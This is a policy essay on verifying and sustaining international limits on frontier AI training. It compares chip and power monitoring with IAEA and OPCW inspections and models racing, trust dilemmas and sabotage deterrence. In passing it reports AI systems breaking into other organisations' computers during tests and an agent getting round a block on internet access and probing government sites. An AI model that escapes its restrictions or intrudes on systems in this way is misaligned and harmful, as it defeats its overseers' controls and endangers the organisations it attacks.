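Inspectors could use the sensors to check how much computation a data centre declares. Suppose power readings suggest that its chips did 100 units of computation in a month, and the owner declares jobs that add up to 80. Inspectors would pick some of the declared jobs at random and rerun parts of them on a small set of computers that both governments trusted. If the results matched, the inspectors could accept the declared 80 units and ask the owner to explain the other 20. The IAEA accounts for plutonium in a similar way. However, an owner might write code designed to fool the check, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the expected total accurately enough.

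Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident of catching violations. Until much more research is done, however, they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, the interception devices and the sensors. Whistleblowing and interviews could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging example because tens of thousands of people worked on it for well over a decade before a senior insider defected.

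Nuclear inspectors' simplest tools would be the quickest to adapt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring the entrances of data centres as the superpowers monitored missile plants, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. Data centres already have fences and cameras, and international inspectors could share them or add their own. Such checks would show whether anyone had added or removed chips, but not what the chips were computing. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* reviews the IAEA's other methods one by one to find more that might apply to AI.

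*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed plan for a treaty. Its draft text would require governments to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared groups of chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten report that monitoring would start at only 16 H100s, few enough to fit in a cupboard or two. Satellites could not find hidden groups that small, so the plan depends on tracking chips from the factory and finding nearly all of those already sold.

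Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control monitored chips, by cutting off their power if necessary, and track new ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first measure to fail as fewer chips are needed for a violation. Iraq exposed the same weakness in the IAEA's system in 1991. They assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

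### A training run in numbers

How quickly that amount shrinks makes a large difference. Suppose two governments agree to ban training runs of more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's advertised peak. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing a run exactly at the limit in that time would take about 145,000 chips. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, including servers and networking. At that rate, 145,000 would need a little over 200 MW, which is more than 20 times the size that satellites can find reliably.

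Suppose better algorithms triple training efficiency, so that the same capability takes a third as many operations, each year. The table keeps the type of chip and the 100 days fixed.

| Years after the agreement | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 217 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 72 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 24 MW |
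| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 8 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | 3 MW |

After two years, about 16,000 chips are enough to reproduce the capability that the limit was meant to stop. During the third year, the run drops below the size that satellites can be expected to find. A cheat could get below that size sooner by training for 300 days instead of 100, which cuts the number of chips needed by two thirds. By the fourth year, 1,800 chips would be enough, which is fewer than the 2,048 H100s that NetworkOcean, a start-up that wants to sink a test capsule in San Francisco Bay, claims to have reserved.

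A fixed threshold would still be easy to police, since a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would remain enormous unless chips improved. But it would limit capabilities less and less as algorithms improved. After two years, a developer could legally train a model as good as one that would have needed nine times the permitted computation when the governments signed. SALT I's ceiling on launchers had the same fault, because each side could add warheads to its missiles without breaking it, but at the assumed rate, better algorithms would weaken a compute limit much faster.

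Governments could instead lower the threshold by two thirds every year to keep the same capability out of reach. The rule would then cover more and more companies and universities, and inspectors would need to find ever smaller sites. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, the strict limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the rate assumed here, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 100 days on about 290 chips, a cluster already far too small for satellites to find.

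The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. If efficiency only doubled each year, the run would still need about 36,000 chips after two years and would stay visible for about four years. Newer chips would shorten that period by doing more work for the same power. In either case, a compute limit would work only for a period of years unless governments also slowed the spread of better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten raise the possibility of research bans, which would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention.

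AI also leaves less room for error than missiles did. If the Soviet Union had hidden 20 land-based missiles in 1987, when it was known to have well over a thousand, the balance would hardly have changed. One hidden data centre could matter far more if it produced a much more capable system. A million untraced chips would allow about seven runs at the original limit, or about 60 two years later. The chips are unlikely to all be in one place, but inspectors would have to account for most of them before they could give a confident answer.

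### Better monitors and harder bargains

Daley doubts that better technology will settle the matter. He discusses a weaker agreement than a cap, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Each could still build as fast as it liked, but would have warning of the other's large runs. He assumes that both governments want this warning, but one that expected a lasting lead might not.

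He first warns of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. To confirm that a training run stayed under the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a company has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

He then argues that better analysis can make this worse. A monitor with good AI tools could combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could also store the reports and learn more from them ten years later. A government that understands this will release less data, even though the new tools would have caught more cheating.

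Daley's remaining warning comes from Nancy Gallagher, a historian of test-ban politics, who showed that technical evidence never settled how much verification was adequate. Opponents of an AI agreement could treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that it can't be verified, as opponents of the test ban did with underground cavities. Their demands for more access would increase the fear of spying, and governments would then restrict access, which would create more doubt. In terms of the earlier condition, politics increases the monitoring one side demands, while better analysis reduces how much the other can safely allow.

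Daley proposes remedies that he expects to slow this cycle but not stop it. Monitoring systems should report whether a company has complied and reveal as little else as possible, and the company should be able to check the reports. Researchers have managed this in six small test cases, but not against a hostile state. Independent experts should also test claims about cheating under conditions that both sides agreed on beforehand, so that opponents of a deal could not restart the same technical argument whenever one was close.

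Monitoring would also have to work during training, because inspectors who discover a banned run after the developer has finished and copied the model would be too late to stop it. The IAEA's timetable would be too slow, since a developer could start a 100-day run the day after a quarterly inspection and finish most of it before the next. Daley wants continuous checks, a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties agreed in advance. Even these measures would miss some advances, because reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation during use, without a new training run to declare.

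Panda also co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* critique of the nuclear analogy, but he makes an exception for verification. He and McKeon write that the main obstacles to good nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. They think governments that can check on each other are less likely to plan for the worst case. They urge researchers to settle definitions and procedures and prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. Governments would also need technical advisers who could explain the results to diplomats. As a start, Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts.

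This modest proposal has a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, then spent years arguing over how to measure them. In 1988 each invited the other's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The treaty took effect in 1990, although Mikhail Gorbachev's new willingness to accept inspectors probably helped as much as the measurements did.

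## Private companies and civilian uses

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at test sites owned by the two governments that wanted the measurements. Most of the data centres that an AI agreement would cover belong to companies with customers and shareholders, so Washington and Beijing would be promising to limit facilities they mostly do not own.

Private companies also helped to build nuclear arsenals. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that the Soviet inspectors in Utah were watching a plant owned by a company called Hercules. But Hercules's only customer for its missile work was the American government, which had signed the treaty. Missiles also earned the two governments nothing, so eliminating some by treaty saved them both money.

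### What a limit would cost

More than a billion people use frontier AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that money was for data centres and the chips inside them.

Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If a company buys $60 billion worth and expects them to last five years, it loses $1 billion for every month they sit idle. A limit on nuclear weapons had no such running cost.

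Under a limit on training new models, companies could still use those chips to run the models they already have, which is where their revenue comes from. If the limit also applied to every rival, each company would save the cost of its next model and lose no customers to a better one. A shared limit would therefore cost a company much less than stopping alone. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose the most, along with companies in second or third place that were spending heavily to catch up. China might object for the same reason, since it is also behind.

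### When civilian and military versions look alike

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a general theory of dual-use technology and arms control in 2023. It starts from the trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets. An agreement needs more monitoring when outsiders have more trouble telling military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe call the ease of telling them apart "distinguishability", and judge it by what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it from one use to the other. They use "integration" for how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more an inspector would learn that has nothing to do with the agreement.

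Agreement should be easiest when a technology has few uses and its military versions are obvious. It should be hardest when the technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions look alike, as with the fermenter. Vaynman and Volpe call this second combination the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The table shows where they place four of these technologies and AI.

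| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | SALT, START and New START |
| Nuclear fuel production | No | Narrowly | The NPT, with close inspection |
| Chemicals | No | Narrowly by armed forces, very widely by industry | A ban on chemical weapons, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
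| Biotechnology, since 1953 | No | Widely | A ban on biological weapons, without inspections |
| AI | No | Widely, and increasingly so | Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts at control to fail |

Missiles were once hard to tell apart from civilian rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme. The United States asked to inspect both missile and space sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in underground silos at remote bases, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and SALT I followed. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets themselves had also become easier to tell apart.

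Five cases fall in the dead zone: biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970, cyber weapons, drones and motor vehicles. States reached almost no agreements to limit any of them. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed partly because any spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it.

The theory gives a convincing reason to expect trouble with AI, but the evidence for applying it there is thin. There are only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe classified them all themselves. They also left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, arguing that states would gain little by limiting them. AI is at least as similar to a microprocessor as it is to a drone, so in making a prediction about AI they are extrapolating from weapons to something that is mostly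 not a weapon.

### Where training clusters differ

Their prediction concerns limits on military AI, such as a ban on certain autonomous weapons. An inspector checking compliance with such a ban would have to examine software to find out what a system was for. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to every large run, whether the model was meant to plan air strikes or answer customer complaints, so inspectors wouldn't need to sort military from civilian work.

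Inspectors would still have to distinguish large training runs from a data centre's other work, which is hard to do from outside. An agreement could make this easier by requiring companies to do their largest training runs in dedicated buildings, so that a cluster of that size anywhere else would be suspicious. A similar separation between missiles and space rockets came about because the armed forces wanted protected silos, so nobody had to pay extra for arms control. Separating AI training would cost companies money, because they now save by switching the same chips between training and serving customers.

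Training clusters also have fewer owners than AI in general. Almost any business can use a model, and many adapt one, but only a handful can afford to train one at the frontier. But the building that houses a frontier training run also holds some of the world's most valuable commercial secrets, and perhaps work for an intelligence agency. Training clusters may therefore belong closer to chemical plants than to drones in the table, which is more hopeful because governments did agree on inspecting chemical plants.

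### Inspectors in private factories

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to inspection. It has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections with about 100 inspectors. Because the members do not own most of these plants, each has to pass laws requiring its companies to declare what they make and let inspectors in.

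The convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. The inspection figures below come from OPCW (2025), and the last column is the number of sites divided by the number inspected.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals with almost no use except as weapons | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
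| Weapon ingredients with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The sites are in 80 countries. Inspectors again made 200 visits in 2025, to 39 countries, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Before the pandemic they made 241 a year. In 2023 they spent 2,234 working days on industry visits, or about 11 days per visit (OPCW, 2024). Verification is cheap by the standards of arms control. Its 2026 budget is €33 million, out of a total of €83 million (OPCW, 2025).

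The International Atomic Energy Agency does more in a much smaller industry. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 places, according to the IAEA. It has about 350 inspectors, according to the headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. They spent more than 14,000 days on site in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports, or roughly 11 days a year per place.

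The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer than any nuclear treaty to giving the United States and China equal access to each other's civilian industry. Both countries accept routine visits by the same international inspectors under the same rules, and in 2024 the OPCW made its 500th industry inspection in China, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This is probably the best reply to the claim that the US-China rivalry makes it impossible to inspect a commercial technology.

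This reply is still incomplete because access is limited. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a site it suspects, but none did so in 2023 or 2024. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that members have not used this right against a violator with a powerful ally. For an AI treaty, the researchers propose continuous monitoring of power use and chip exports, with inspections that start automatically when the data look wrong, so that no government has to make an accusation.

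One inspection every few decades would also be far too rare for AI, but there would be far fewer sites to inspect. If an agreement covered 100 large data centres, the OPCW's industry inspectors could spend 22 days a year at each, and the IAEA's inspectors could spend 140.

### How companies keep their secrets

Commercial secrecy was a serious issue in both nuclear and chemical inspections. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany accepted inspections anyway, partly because it wanted Moscow to see that it was not building a bomb. Chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see before the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993.

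The protections are mostly procedural. Inspectors agree in advance where they will go and what they will look at, and companies can cover unrelated equipment. Inspectors took samples during only six of their 200 industry visits in 2024, and during none in 2021 or 2022. In India, the inspected company receives a copy of the preliminary findings, and the country's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention then keeps the final report confidential. The OPCW is so strict about confidentiality that its annual reports still call one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons "a State Party", because that country asked not to be named.

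Secrecy makes reporting less accurate. Members reported 807 large transfers of the less restricted chemicals in 2023, and the exporter's and importer's declarations did not match for 567 (70 percent) of them. Most of these mismatches are presumably clerical errors, but some could conceal smuggling. AI chips should be easier to track than tonnes of liquid because a manufacturer can give each chip a serial number.

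Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's verification tools. She suggests that companies could send a confidential inventory of their hardware to an international body, much as states report their nuclear material. She rates this as barely feasible for now, because no such body exists and nobody could compel a company to report. She thinks companies could more easily expand the safety information they already publish. But each company decides for itself what to publish, and it can stop publishing when a rival does.

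AI inspectors would also need unusual skills, which are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors paid $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is roughly the OPCW's entire budget but about 0.01 percent of what the four American companies planned to invest in 2026. Governments could afford such salaries more easily than they could justify them. Higher pay would not solve the problem of how fast AI changes. Chemical weapons have changed so little that the rules of 1997, when the convention took effect, still mostly work, but AI inspectors might have to rewrite theirs every year or two.

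### Cheating by governments

The major inspection failures in dual-use industries have involved governments, and rarely private companies. In Iraq before 1991, for example, IAEA inspectors correctly checked the sites they were allowed to see but missed the secret work next door.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal, which inspectors watched it destroy. From 2014 onwards the OPCW told members that the declaration had gaps, but for ten years these doubts made little difference to Bashar al-Assad's government. The OPCW raised 26 issues, seven of which have been resolved. Inspectors could begin to look properly only after the government fell in December 2024. More than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them by March 2026.

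Inspectors can lose access altogether. According to heise online, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites, and the inspectors had to leave.

For AI, these cases suggest that companies might be easier to hold to an agreement than governments. A company that cheats has to hide it from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors, and any of its employees can report it. But the American or Chinese government could order a company to help it cheat and to keep quiet, so private ownership is a safeguard only in a country where companies can refuse such orders.

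The chemical convention does not limit how much fertiliser or plastic the world makes, and the IAEA has never told a country to build fewer reactors. Their inspectors check only that a few products do not go towards weapons. An agreement to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI would be similar, but one to slow the development of frontier models would restrict the main product of the companies under inspection. There is no record of the chemical or nuclear industry accepting such a limit.

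### Peaceful technology in return for restraint

Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members that have such technology to share it. The members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their own promise to work towards disarmament.

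The exchange had a drawback from the beginning, because a country that learns to run reactors and handle their fuel also learns much of what it needs to make a weapon. The State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be closest to a bomb. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

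AI has an advantage over nuclear technology in that a company can let people in another country use a model over the internet without giving them a copy, and can watch for misuse and cut off abusers. Nuclear suppliers could not keep the reactor at home and sell only the electricity. The United States and China could offer cheap access to their best models, along with help using them for medicine or farming, to countries that agreed not to train dangerous models of their own.

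Much of what such an offer would contain is already for sale, and companies in both countries publish some capable models for anyone to download, so governments would be offering less than they appear to be. The most valuable models belong to companies, which would want payment. Countries that accepted the offer would also depend on a supplier that could cut off their access in a dispute. This problem is milder under the NPT's bargain, because a country with a reactor can store several years' fuel.

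The larger limitation is that the bargain was never meant to restrain the leading rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union already had the technology and kept their weapons. An AI version might help persuade Brazil or Saudi Arabia to hold back, but it would give the United States and China no reason to restrain themselves. Chips are the one thing the United States has that China wants. The United States could in principle trade access to chips for limits on how China uses them, but in November 2026 it was tightening its restrictions on that access.

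### What the companies did in 2026

No arms manufacturer ever asked for a slowdown in the nuclear race, but some AI companies asked for one in AI in 2026. Earlier that year, in February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, a policy that follows the logic of an arms race.

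OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer, after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Following the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted the large run.

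"Pacing" became a common word for a shared slowdown in 2026, the year of an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- coordination across the industry on the pace of progress
- cooperation between countries

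Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay appeared.

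Amodei was asking for everyone to slow down together, and a company can consistently support a shared limit while refusing to stop alone. But that refusal means the agreement so far covers only the least demanding step, placing evaluators inside companies. The evaluators may find dangers earlier, and they might one day check compliance with a limit, but their presence alone does not slow development.

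OpenAI's decisions in late September were more expensive. After one of its agents got round a block on internet access during training, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools until it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI gave up revenue, but it also avoided the embarrassment of selling a model that did not reliably stay within its instructions. Its reasons concerned its own product, so a company whose tests had gone well would have had no similar reason to wait.

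On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It does not limit what a company may build. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

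Andy Hall's four requirements for industry self-regulation, which Niall Ferguson quotes, are a fair test of the accord. It has broad participation among the leading American developers and, if the auditors are good, some independent assessment, but it has no penalty for leaving and no regulator or court to back it. It may be most useful as preparation for any future negotiation between Washington and Beijing, because American companies would already be used to admitting outsiders, a practice the IAEA and the OPCW both had to build up slowly.

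### Few companies, each of them powerful

An agreement should be easier to run with so few frontier developers. The OPCW deals with more than 5,000 sites, whereas the leading American AI companies are few enough that their chief executives have met around one table at the White House. These companies depend on the same few chip suppliers. A government that wanted to stop one of them would know where to find it, and their employees have shown they are willing to resign and speak publicly.

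The same concentration gives each company a great deal of influence over whether an agreement is reached. Arms manufacturers had influence too. In 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made his support for SALT I conditional on money for new submarines and bombers, and the companies that built them gained from the deal. Governments could compensate manufacturers that lost business because they were the only buyers and could order something else. No government could easily do this for AI companies, whose customers are spread across the economy and whose share prices affect millions of people's pensions.

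The chemical industry may be the better guide to how companies behave. The main American trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to shape its inspections. Poison gas was a negligible part of its members' business, so the treaty threatened little of their revenue. They could also have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join. An AI agreement could create a similar incentive by denying advanced chips to companies from countries that refused to join, provided the countries that make the chips took part. But it could keep companies' losses similarly small only if it left most of their AI business unrestricted.

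This points towards narrow limits, such as limits on systems that help make biological weapons. Companies could accept these at little cost and might welcome them as protection from lawsuits. A company's position on a general slowdown depends on whether it is ahead. A leader can gain from a freeze that keeps its rivals behind, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of pacing while Meta, which was trying to catch up, did not. OpenAI and Anthropic may also sincerely fear what they are building. Either way, a government cannot rely on support from companies that would change their minds if they fell behind.

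## Would AI rivals have reason, and time, to keep an agreement?

A government that wants to limit its AI companies needs its own reason to keep the agreement, because some of the companies will want to leave. In the nuclear race, mutual vulnerability gave both superpowers a reason, since neither could expect to win a war. It also gave them time, because a cheater with a secret stock of extra missiles would still have faced retaliation.

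AI rivals might have neither reason nor time to keep an agreement. An AI system may accidentally harm the country that built it, and a large enough lead might be decisive before anyone else could respond.

### Accidents and retaliation

The threat of retaliation deters a deliberate attack but does nothing to prevent an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that this limit removes the main source of Cold War restraint.

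In the nuclear version of the model, a country strikes first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. With an even chance of success and a fixed cost of 1, the prize must exceed 12 if retaliation would do 10 units of damage, and 102 if it would do 100. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive.

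In the AI version, *D* drops out because a country that waits while its rival builds a dangerous system suffers the same catastrophe as the rival. Waiting therefore makes it no safer, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

This gloomy result depends on the rival going ahead whatever the first country does. An agreement is meant to change that. If one country's restraint makes the other's more likely, waiting does reduce the risk, and the size of the disaster matters again.

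### A payoff example

An example with invented numbers shows when restraint could hold. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 10 to a country, sharing the benefits of AI is worth 6, losing is worth 2 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe if one side races. If its rival holds back, a country can expect 10(1 − *q*) from racing and 6 from holding back too. Racing is the better choice when 10(1 − *q*) is more than 6, so when *q* is below 40 percent.

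Suppose that if both countries race, each is equally likely to win and each adds a separate risk *q*. Each country's expected payoff is then 6(1 − *q*)². The table gives one country's payoff in each case.

| Risk *q* | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

At 20 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. At 50 percent it is what *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to do whatever its rival does. Restraint by both can therefore last, but so can racing by both. Above about 67 percent, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races.

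In a trust dilemma, each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. At a risk of 41 percent, holding back is the better choice only if a government is at least 90 percent sure its rival will too. At 45 percent it needs to be 59 percent sure, and at 50 percent only one-third sure. Inspections and candid talks are most useful just above the threshold, where a little doubt is enough to restart the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that this could goad Beijing into joining one. In the example, a government can start a race neither side wanted just by convincing its rival that it intends to race.

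The 40 percent threshold comes from the ratio of the value of sharing to the value of winning. *The Manhattan Trap* considers a government that sees only a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence. At that risk, restraint can hold in the example only if winning is worth less than about 6.7, which is barely more than sharing is worth. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about whether a race is inevitable, because they value winning differently.

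A Lawfare essay suggests the prize is small. Weapons developed in one country have always spread quickly to others able to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy, so the essay predicts a competition with no end point and little reward for a temporary lead. If winning were worth 7, the threshold would fall to 14 percent. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly subtracts a country's losses from AI accidents and misuse from its gains, which makes recklessness look less advantageous.

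The example also assumes that a country racing alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, but its rival might notice and catch up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for this, and treats winning as worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating. At the risk of catastrophe it assumes, cooperation is stable unless a government believes it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning by breaking the agreement. Few governments would have good reason to be that confident, but leaders who start races are often overconfident.

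### When the rivals disagree about the risk

Suppose one government puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 50 percent, and each knows the other's view. The confident government would race against a restrained rival, because it expects 8 from racing and 6 from mutual restraint. The worried government knows this and races too, because by its own estimate it can expect 1.5 if it races and 1 if it does not. Both governments end up racing, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

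Nuclear rivals had much less room for this kind of disagreement, because both knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. No event comparable to Hiroshima has shown how dangerous AI is, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer's confidence in its own safety methods is justified.

The worried government could try to change its rival's mind by sharing evidence of the danger. But safety research can have the opposite effect. If a new technique convinced both governments that the risk had fallen from 50 to 30 percent, racing alone would be worth 7, and restraint would no longer be stable. The remaining option is to make racing less likely to succeed.

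### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence could expect them to disable its project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that governments already have the means to carry out such sabotage. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

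They particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They think this is both the most likely way to gain an overwhelming lead and a likely way to lose control. A government that saw a rival attempting it would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities, giving the rival a chance to stop at each step.

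MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but a maiming attack would come before the rival finished its system, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened. Hendrycks and Khoja compare maiming with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They need MAIM to last only for some years, until governments can set up an arrangement that is easier to verify.

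MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, much as the ABM Treaty left cities open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the right level of security would be hard to achieve, because a project must be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for a hostile government to watch its progress and sabotage the project. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

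#### Knowing when to act

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the red line as MAIM's main weakness. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to be good at programming will also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a government would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

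Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. But a vague threat works better when both sides can see the event it concerns. Everybody would notice if the power grid failed, whereas the automation of research happens inside a company's computers.

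#### Whether sabotage would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a government that halts its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. In the payoff example, if successful sabotage would merely return the government that sees a 20 percent risk to the shared outcome, worth 6, then racing gets it either 8 or 6, and it loses nothing by trying. If sabotage instead left it with only 2, because it had wasted its money and fallen behind, racing would be worse than the shared outcome once the chance of successful sabotage exceeded one in three.

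MIRI doubts that sabotage could do that much damage. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed down but kept going. MIRI admits that this is a small sample. To make failure harmful enough, a government might have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, and risk a much larger war.

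Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They may well be right that the threat would delay the project, but the delay only helps if governments use it to agree on something else.

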